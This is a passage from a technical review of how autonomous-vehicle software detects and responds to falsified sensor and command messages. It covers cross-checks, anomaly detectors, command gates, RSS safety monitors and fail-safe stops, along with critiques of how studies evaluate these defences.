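The car's own motion is also evidence. If a position message places the car three metres to the left of where it was a tenth of a second ago, while the wheels and steering show it driving straight, the message is probably false. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes monitors that compare a car's dynamics, actuators and estimated state in this way. The same comparison works for commands, because a car that isn't slowing down after a hard braking command has a fault somewhere. Autoware's documentation requires the software that connects Autoware to a vehicle to report an error in that case.

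These comparisons must be precise to be of much use. A check that detects only jumps of a metre or more would have missed the small position errors that disrupted OpenPlanner.

### Checking the whole system from one place

Many nodes can't make these comparisons because they don't receive the necessary data. Planning, for example, may get a list of objects without the camera images and lidar points behind it. *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022) adds code to the driving software that collects selected data from across the system and passes it to a central module, where engineers can install whatever checks they want. A check there could compare an object report with the lidar data and the car's speed at the same moment.

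Zhang and colleagues tested AVMaestro on Apollo 6.0 and found that it added an almost negligible delay. Existing intrusion detection methods also became more accurate when given data from the whole system. These results are encouraging for cross-checking in general and suggest that a carmaker could add such checks without redesigning every node. But better detection makes driving safer only if the car then responds well and in time. A central module is also an attractive target, since an intruder who controlled it could interfere with every check at once.

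*Guardauto* (2020) divides the driving software into isolated components, each with its own protection, rather than relying on a single centre. When several components fail, their protections together trace the flow of data back to the original fault and restore only the component responsible. For example, if bad position data causes errors in both planning and control, the system would restore localization and leave the other two running. This keeps more of the car's software available than restarting everything would.

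### Learned anomaly detection

Engineers can't write a rule for every strange message, so some researchers train software to recognise normal behaviour and raise an alarm when something departs from it. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) tested several such detectors on ROSPaCe, a set of 30 million samples from a ROS 2 system that monitors train carriages. The samples include network traffic, operating-system measurements and a few measurements from ROS 2 itself. The table shows three of the detectors. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and detection rates.

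| Detector | Accuracy | Attack samples detected | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and Afghah's own method | 87.9% | 95.4% | Roughly a third |
| LODA, trained on normal data | 88.8% | 88.7% | About 10% |
| Gaussian mixture model, trained on normal data | 94.7% | 100% | Practically all |

The Gaussian mixture model has the best accuracy, 94.7%, but would be useless in a car because it classified almost every normal sample as an attack. We can infer this because it detected every attack and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was also 94.7%. The two figures can match at that level only if the model recognised almost no normal samples as normal. Its accuracy was still high because about 95% of the test samples came from attacks.

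On an ordinary drive, nearly all messages are genuine, and even LODA's 10% would be far too many false alarms. If π is the share of samples that come from an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

If one sample in 10,000 came from an attack, then in a million samples LODA would detect 89 of the 100 attack samples and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct, and a car that stopped for every alarm would stop too often to be usable.

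When the researchers trained LODA on a mixture of normal and attack data, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 14.0%, probably because most of the mixture came from attacks and the detector learned to treat them as normal. A carmaker would therefore need recordings that it knows to be clean. Labelled examples of attacks can also help, though they only exist for attacks that someone has already thought of. In a ROS 2 ground vehicle study that Boone and Afghah cite, a detector trained with labels reached 97% accuracy, while one trained without them reached 64%.

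The choice of attacks in both studies is a larger limitation. The ROSPaCe attacks scanned the system, overloaded it or crashed its nodes, and the attacks on the ground vehicle flooded a topic with messages. The results do not show whether a detector would notice a single well-formed message reporting a stop sign in the wrong place, because such a message would barely change network traffic.

A detector that learns how the vehicle moves has a better chance of catching spoofed messages. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a mathematical model of the vehicle with machine learning to describe normal driving, and departures from that description trigger a response. This is a learned version of the motion checks described above, so it has the same difficulty telling an attack from an unusual but genuine manoeuvre, such as a swerve around a child.

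### Command gates

Whatever earlier checks miss may still have to pass a command gate. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* receives commands from the planning and control software, from an external source such as a remote operator, and from the emergency handler. It selects one source, limits its command and sends the result to the vehicle. The limits cover speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), steering angle and how quickly that angle changes. A separate set of limits applies while the car switches from manual to automatic driving.

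Many of these limits depend on speed, for good reason. For a car with wheelbase *L* and steering angle *θ*, the sideways acceleration in a steady turn is roughly

*a* = *v*² tan *θ* / *L*

A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering angle of 5 degrees has a lateral acceleration of about 0.8 m/s² at 18 km/h, a gentle turn. At 72 km/h, the same angle gives 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can hold. A fixed limit on the angle would therefore be too strict for parking or too loose for a motorway.

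When a command exceeds a limit, Autoware's gate reduces it to the limit instead of discarding it. A false command to steer violently becomes a command to steer as sharply as the gate allows. Autoware also publishes a message when the limits take effect. According to its documentation, this message during automatic driving is a sign that something upstream needs attention. The gate is therefore also a simple detector, though a badly tuned controller can trigger it too.

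The gate is only useful if every command has to go through it. Haque and colleagues found that the possible paths from Autoware's inputs to its safety-relevant outputs were concentrated in its gates and command selector, which makes the gate a sensible place for a check. But Autoware's gate is a ROS 2 node that publishes on a topic, so the car's permission files must allow only the gate to publish on that topic.

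OpenPilot puts its final check on separate hardware. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post by OpenPilot's developer comma.ai, describes a small board called the panda that sits between the driving computer and the car. A setting on the board determines whether any control message may reach the car. Turning on cruise control enables the messages, and cancelling it or pressing the brake pedal blocks them at once. The board also limits what the messages can do. None of this depends on the neural network, so the limits should still hold if someone misleads the network. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards of this general kind, which block unsafe commands while a machine is running.

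OpenPilot's current documentation also gives a figure for steering. According to its *Safety* page, the strongest steering the system allows takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance grows with the square of the time, so after 2.5 seconds the car would have moved

1 m × (2.5 / 0.9)² ≈ 7.7 m

That is about two lanes, so the limit can't keep the car in its lane until an average driver reacts.

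In the OpenPilot tests, command limits added little protection without emergency braking. A gate that checks only the size of a command will allow hard braking even when a lorry is close behind.

### Independent safety monitors

A safety monitor does take the surroundings into account. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye introduced in 2017, defines safe distances mathematically. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

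*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap is any smaller, the monitor requires the car to brake, whatever action the driving agent has chosen.

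The guarantee depends on correct measurements. If a false object report places the car ahead at 60 metres when it is really at 25, the formula will show a safe gap. A backup controller, which takes over when the main driving agent is about to do something dangerous, also depends on correct measurements. Engineers can make the backup simple enough, perhaps just braking in the lane, to prove how it will behave, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. But a monitor has to switch to the backup while the car can still stop, that is, before the safety margin *δ* used in DriveFI reaches zero. If the monitor calculates *δ* from a false distance, it may switch too late. It therefore needs its own source of data, as emergency braking did in the OpenPilot tests.

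A monitor can also correct the planned path. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checked Apollo's planned trajectories against formal rules and changed a trajectory when it was likely to break one. In tests with two versions of Apollo and a collection of traffic-law violations, the monitor significantly improved compliance with Chinese traffic law and added little computing time. This is good evidence that a monitor can correct planning mistakes while the car is driving. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can protect against false messages, because a rule about giving way to pedestrians can't help if the reports leave the pedestrian out.

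### When a check fails

A car needs a safe way to respond to a suspected false message as well as a way to detect it. If planning rejects the only report of a pedestrian and the report was true, the car doesn't know the pedestrian is there, and the check itself has caused the danger. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises most research in this area for treating detection separately from control and offering only a few preset responses.

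The car can sometimes manage briefly without new reports. A stop sign doesn't move, so the planning module can estimate the distance to it by subtracting how far the car has travelled from the last trusted distance. If the measured speed is wrong by 2%, the error after 40 metres is only 0.8 metres. An old report of a pedestrian loses its value much sooner, because someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could be three metres away in any direction after two seconds.

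If the car loses a sensor but still has others it can trust, it can continue at a lower speed. Suppose the remaining sensors detect obstacles reliably up to 30 metres away, and the car needs 0.5 seconds to respond and can then brake at 5 m/s². It has to be able to stop within that distance, so

0.5*v* + *v*² / 10 ≤ 30

which gives a top speed of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. Degraded driving of this kind lets a car leave a tunnel or a level crossing before it stops. On a fast motorway, though, a car at 54 km/h may itself be a hazard.

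When the car can't continue safely, it has to stop, and where it stops matters. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre and its result a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) lists places that might qualify as minimal risk, depending on the circumstances. They range from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department.

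Autoware's *Fail-safe* page describes three such manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, an emergency stop with as much braking as possible, and pulling over to the side of the road. Pulling over is switched off in the standard configuration, so the car stops without moving to the side of the road. The car can change from a comfortable stop to an emergency stop but not back again. Harder braking gives a following driver far less time to notice. From 50 km/h, a car takes about 96 metres to stop when braking at 1 m/s² and about 16 metres at 6 m/s².

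Stopping in the lane requires the least information, though it may look like the worst option. To pull over, a car needs data on where the shoulder is and whether anyone is on it, which comes from perception and localization messages that may no longer be trustworthy. A proposed international standard for these manoeuvres, outlined in BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, begins with the simplest ones, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A sensible design would stop in the lane only if too little trustworthy data remains to pull over.

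A car that stops whenever a message looks suspicious also gives an attacker an easy way to cause harm. On a busy motorway, a safeguard that makes an emergency stop in response to a false message could cause the kind of pile-up that Jayaratne and colleagues simulated. A stop is easier to justify when the evidence is strong or when driving on would be more dangerous. After a single odd report, slowing down and waiting for the next one will often be enough. By default, Autoware can return to normal driving once a problem clears, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

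Human takeover avoids some of these difficulties, because a person can look at the road without relying on the car's messages. OpenPilot depends on the driver being able to take over. Its developers write that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system that requires an attentive driver, so its safety board can block a doubtful command. A driverless car that did nothing at 100 km/h would soon crash.

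Drivers also need time to take over. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains that a driver may respond to a simple situation in a fraction of a second but can need tens of seconds for one that requires thought. In ten seconds at 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres. Takeover therefore suits a problem that develops slowly, such as a sensor that gradually becomes unreliable, provided the car can keep driving safely until the driver is ready. It is much less useful against a false steering command, which can take a car out of its lane in little more than a second. Autoware's documentation includes a function for requesting a takeover, but its developers haven't released it yet, so a team that wants a driver as its fallback has to build that function itself.

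## Testing whether a safeguard works

Researchers need to compare how the car drives with and without the safeguard, as well as measuring detection, because detection figures alone don't show two problems. A safeguard can detect every false message and still fail to prevent a crash. It can also prevent crashes during an attack but make the car brake unnecessarily on ordinary drives.

### Four kinds of drive

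A sound test has four conditions, each with the same roads, traffic and driving software.

| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | How often the car fails anyway | Whether the safeguard causes new failures |
| False data | How much harm the false data does | How much of that harm remains |

It is tempting to skip normal drives with the safeguard on, because nothing is supposed to happen in them. But nearly all real driving is of this kind. Suppose a safeguard prevents 50 crashes in every 100 attacked drives and causes one extra crash in every 10,000 normal drives. If *q* is the share of drives under attack, the safeguard reduces crashes overall only if

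0.5*q* > 0.0001(1 − *q*)

which means that attackers must target more than about one drive in 5,000. If attacks are rarer than that, the car is safer without the safeguard.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) comes close to the full design. It tests a defence against mirrors that make a car's lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there. In CARLA, Autoware approached such a mirror ten times per condition at each of two tilts. It stopped in all 20 drives without the defence and in none of the 20 with it. At one tilt, the researchers also tested the mirror with its reflection switched off, and the car drove past, so the mirror's physical presence did not cause the stops. In 25 normal drives, the defence removed no lidar points, so planning received exactly the same data as without it. This is stronger evidence that the defence doesn't disrupt normal driving than the absence of false stops.

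The repeated drives differed only in the software's start-up timing, so they provide little evidence about other roads. If false data causes a crash in 40% of runs and a safeguard halves that rate, a researcher needs about 80 runs per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Showing that a safeguard seldom misfires takes much longer. By the rule of three, a researcher needs about 3,000 hours of normal driving without a false emergency stop to support a claim of less than one per 1,000 hours.

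### Detection, delay and what the car does

Researchers can measure detection per message or per attack, and the two rates can differ greatly. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2024), in *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors*, tested five detectors on the ROS 2 train-carriage data that Boone and Afghah also used. The best one recognised about 91% of the attack records but detected only half of the attacks. (The study prints 99.1% of records, but this doesn't fit its accuracy and F1 figures.)

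A detector can recognise most attack records and still miss a whole type of attack, because some attacks produce far more records than others. Some attacks flooded the network and produced hundreds of thousands of records each, while an attack that crashed a node produced about 50. The detector recognised most of the flood records but missed every node crash. Conversely, on a different device, the same method recognised 31% of the records for one kind of fault but detected 84% of its occurrences. One correct alarm per attack may be enough if it comes early, so counting detected attacks is usually more useful than counting detected records.

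Puccetti and Ceccarelli measure delay from the start of an attack to the first correct alarm. An undetected attack has no delay to measure, so a study needs to report the detection rate alongside the average delay. They found that a more sensitive setting sometimes increased the average delay because the detector caught additional attacks, but late.

The last measure is the car's behaviour. In the physical stop-sign trials of *RACF* (2026), a defence succeeds only if the car stops within a safe distance. Braking too late counts as a failure, even if the software eventually detected the problem.

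Crash totals can mislead unless researchers trace the causes. When *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* combined all nine groups of false messages, the simulated traffic had 66 collisions, the same number as in the normal hour, but seven of the collisions in the combined test involved false messages. A safeguard that prevented those seven could easily have looked useless if other collisions had happened by chance.

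### Seven defences in one study

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* reports good detection figures but poor driving results. Sakhai and colleagues built a defence for each of their seven falsifications. They also trained a model called EfficientAD on normal sensor data to score how unusual new data looked.

In the main results, the safeguard had a detection rate over 95% with under 5% false positives and fully mitigated false satellite positions, but 30–45% "trajectory drift" remained after camera and depth attacks.

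| What was false | Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Replace suspected noise with nearby pixel values | Limited |
| Depth image | Limit the range and smooth suspicious edges | Limited |
| Event-camera data | Filter out dense noise | Limited |
| Lidar data | Remove distant points and very dense clusters | Partial |
| Satellite position | Check against the route and a speed limit | Full |
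| Flow of sensor data | Monitor timing and store delayed readings | Partial |
| Steering command | Compare with the last 50 commands | Partial |

The drift figure is hard to use because Sakhai and colleagues don't explain what it is a percentage of. It could mean that 30–45% of the original deviation remained. If the car had strayed two metres without the defence, it would stray 0.6 to 0.9 metres with it. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it could either stay in the lane or cross the line. But this reading would mean the defences removed more than half of the deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers calling their effect limited. The figure could also be the share of the route on which the car was off course. A distance in metres and the time spent outside the lane would have been clearer.

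The study also gives no driving results for normal drives with the defences on, though some of the defences could plausibly interfere with driving. Sakhai and colleagues acknowledge that the camera filter sometimes reduced image quality. The lidar filter removes very dense clusters of points, but a real vehicle close ahead can produce a dense cluster too. The lidar didn't steer this car, so the problem couldn't have shown up as a crash.

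The steering defence raises a similar question. It calculates

*z* = (new command − average of recent commands) / standard deviation of recent commands

and replaces the new command with the average if *z* is above 3 or below −3. On a straight road, the recent commands may average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. A genuine one-degree turn then gives *z* = 5, and the defence would at first replace it with zero. A sudden swerve around a child would be even further from the average. Normal drives with bends and emergency manoeuvres would show whether this happens in practice.

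### The position check used the simulator's true position

The defence against false satellite positions raises an alarm if the reported position is more than 5 metres from the planned route or the calculated speed exceeds 20 metres per second. It then switches to the "true transform", Sakhai and colleagues' term for the exact position and orientation that CARLA keeps for every object.

A real car has no such record of its true position, which is why it needs satellite positioning. The test therefore shows that the check detected the false positions, but success was guaranteed once it had. A real car would have to estimate its position from its wheels, motion sensors, cameras or a map, and each estimate has errors. If the distance measured from the wheels were 1% too high, the estimate would be 10 metres wrong after a kilometre.

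The speed limit of 20 metres per second is a separate problem. It equals 72 km/h, so ordinary motorway driving would trigger the alarm continuously. The study lists highway driving among its scenarios, but these false alarms would have done no visible harm in the simulator, because the position was already correct and would have been replaced with the simulator's true position. On a real car, each false alarm would replace a good satellite position with a rougher estimate.

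The reported success also covers only large errors. The false positions were well beyond the 5-metre limit, whereas errors of about 20 to 25 centimetres were enough to disrupt OpenPlanner. The experiment therefore doesn't support "full mitigation", only the narrower conclusion that a simple route check can detect a large false jump in position.

### Scores from the two camera detectors

The anomaly scores for the ordinary camera clearly separate normal images from noisy ones. In the example drive, the mean and standard deviation for normal images were both zero to six decimal places. Noisy images averaged 0.389 without the filter and 0.378 with it. This was an easy test, because the noise was so heavy that counting black and white pixels would probably have detected it. The scores also give some evidence about the filter. It lowered the average score by only 3%, so the detector rated filtered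 images almost as abnormal as unfiltered ones.

The event camera's scores overlap much more. Normal data averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and attacked data averaged about 0.75. If the normal scores roughly follow a normal distribution, 5% of them are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires a threshold of about

0.61 + 1.645 × 0.12 ≈ 0.81

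The average attacked score is below this threshold, so if attacked scores have the same spread as normal ones, the detector misses about two thirds of attacked frames. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would catch about 95% of attacked frames but also flag about 68% of normal ones.

With the event filter on, attacked data averaged 0.55, lower than the average for normal data. At the 0.81 threshold, the detector would flag only about 2% of these frames. The filter apparently removed much of what the detector responds to, although Sakhai and colleagues still describe the filtered data as compromised. Researchers therefore need to test a filter and a detector together as well as separately.

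Sakhai and colleagues report over 95% detection with under 5% false positives for both cameras, but they don't explain how they calculated these rates. They say that the event camera needs carefully tuned thresholds, but they give no threshold. Combining the two cameras' results wouldn't explain the detection rate, because with equal numbers of frames, perfect detection on one and 32% on the other would average 66%.

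The scores might not follow a normal distribution, the example drive might not be typical, or the researchers might have judged groups of frames. Averaging *n* independent scores divides their standard deviation by √*n*, so averages of about eight frames could reach both reported rates. But consecutive frames resemble each other, so it would probably take more than eight. Without knowing the threshold and the unit judged, a reader shouldn't rely on the 95% figure for the event camera. The figure is also irrelevant to this car's safety, because the car didn't use the event camera to drive.

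### From a percentage to alarms per hour

Sakhai and colleagues collected sensor data ten times a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. If 5% of normal frames cause a false alarm, that is 1,800 alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. If 5% of whole six-minute drives do, that is one every two hours. The published rate could mean either, and the two differ by a factor of 3,600.

Puccetti and Ceccarelli define their false positive rate as false alarms divided by all alarms, while the usual definition divides false alarms by all normal samples. Their rate can't be converted into alarms per hour without knowing how many alarms there were.

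A safeguard can reduce false alarms by responding only after several consecutive frames raise an alarm. If each normal frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that *k* normal frames in a row all raise one is 0.05<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows the effect on false alarms and average delay for a detector that recognises 95% of attacked frames and for one that recognises 32%, the estimate for the event camera.

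| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour | Average delay at 95% | Average delay at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 90 | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.3 s | 4.3 s |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 s | 13.9 s |

For the better detector, requiring three alarms adds about 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres. This seems a good trade, although 4.5 emergency stops an hour would still be far too many. For the weaker detector, the same rule adds four seconds, which is longer than the 1.3 to 1.4 seconds it took false steering commands to lead to a hazard in the OpenPilot tests by Zhou and colleagues.

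The figures in the false-alarm column are too low because errors in successive frames are rarely independent. Low sun that confuses a detector in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. If the 1,800 false alarms came in groups of ten consecutive frames, there would be 180 groups an hour, and a rule requiring three in a row would not remove any of them.

A physical experiment shows the same trade-off. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) required two positive results in a row for a sensor alarm and three out of six for an alarm about the robot's wheels. The average delays were 0.35 and 0.61 seconds, mostly because of these rules. At about 5 centimetres per second, the robot travelled 3 centimetres during the longer delay, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 17 metres.

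Some detectors keep a running total of the evidence instead of counting alarms. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* includes one that compares OpenPilot's commands with those of a second, learned controller. If δ is the difference between them and *b* is an allowance for ordinary disagreement, the total *S* changes at each step according to

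new *S* = max(0, *S* + δ − *b*)

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. With δ = 3 and *b* = 1, *S* grows by 2 at each step, so the alarm comes at the sixth step with a threshold of 10 and at the eleventh with a threshold of 20. *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for its own detector, in which a higher threshold gives better protection against false alarms but weaker guarantees on missed attacks and delay.

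### Detection is only the first step

In one of Sakhai and colleagues' drives (episode 27), the car crashed during two separate attacks, the second time with the defences on. The second crash shows that the defences could fail, but it is poor evidence of how much they helped, because the two attacks began at different points in the drive.

Poor detection is an unlikely explanation. Sakhai and colleagues write that their model identified attacks on the camera, but that the filtered images often remained badly corrupted. Detecting an attack did not make the car slow down, stop or switch to another sensor. They propose such responses, including handing control to a person, as future work.

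A response also has to finish in time:

detection delay + response time < time until the hazard

A detection delay of 0.3 seconds plus an average driver's reaction time comes to 2.8 seconds. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, that is shorter than the average time to a hazard with false acceleration, but too long for false steering.

The car then needs trustworthy data and a controller that can use it. *SpecGuard* (2024) shows this with a simulated drone that received false satellite positions. The drone crashed when the software reconstructed its state but left the usual controller in charge, and recovered when the software also used a controller trained for recovery. In a test of 1,200 missions, the recovery controller did worse without the reconstructed state.

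Late detection can corrupt the data needed for recovery. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) warns that this can lead to wrong recovery actions, and recommends using only records from before the attack. Sakhai and colleagues' steering defence, for example, averages a history of 50 commands, which covers five seconds at ten commands a second. If the alarm comes two seconds after the false commands begin, 20 of those 50 may already be false. The 2022 study also recommends identifying which sensor is wrong, because a vehicle that stops relying on any of its sensors may manoeuvre too cautiously or too aggressively.

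Chen and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they measured accidents. They tested six traffic scenarios and two starting distances. When their detector raised an alarm, the learned controller took over from OpenPilot. The table shows the results when the reported distance to the car ahead was false.

| Response | Forward collisions | Lane departures or side collisions | Runs without an accident |
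|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Learned controller | 1.7% | 65.8% | 32.5% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The learned controller prevented 98% of the forward collisions, but it was poor at keeping the car in its lane, so most runs still ended in an accident. Counting only forward collisions would have overstated how well it worked.

Both responses received correct data, much as Sakhai and colleagues' position check did. Assuming correct data is more realistic here, because a real car can have a separate radar to measure the distance ahead. However, the published results don't compare normal drives with each safeguard on and off, so they can't show how often emergency braking would stop the car unnecessarily.
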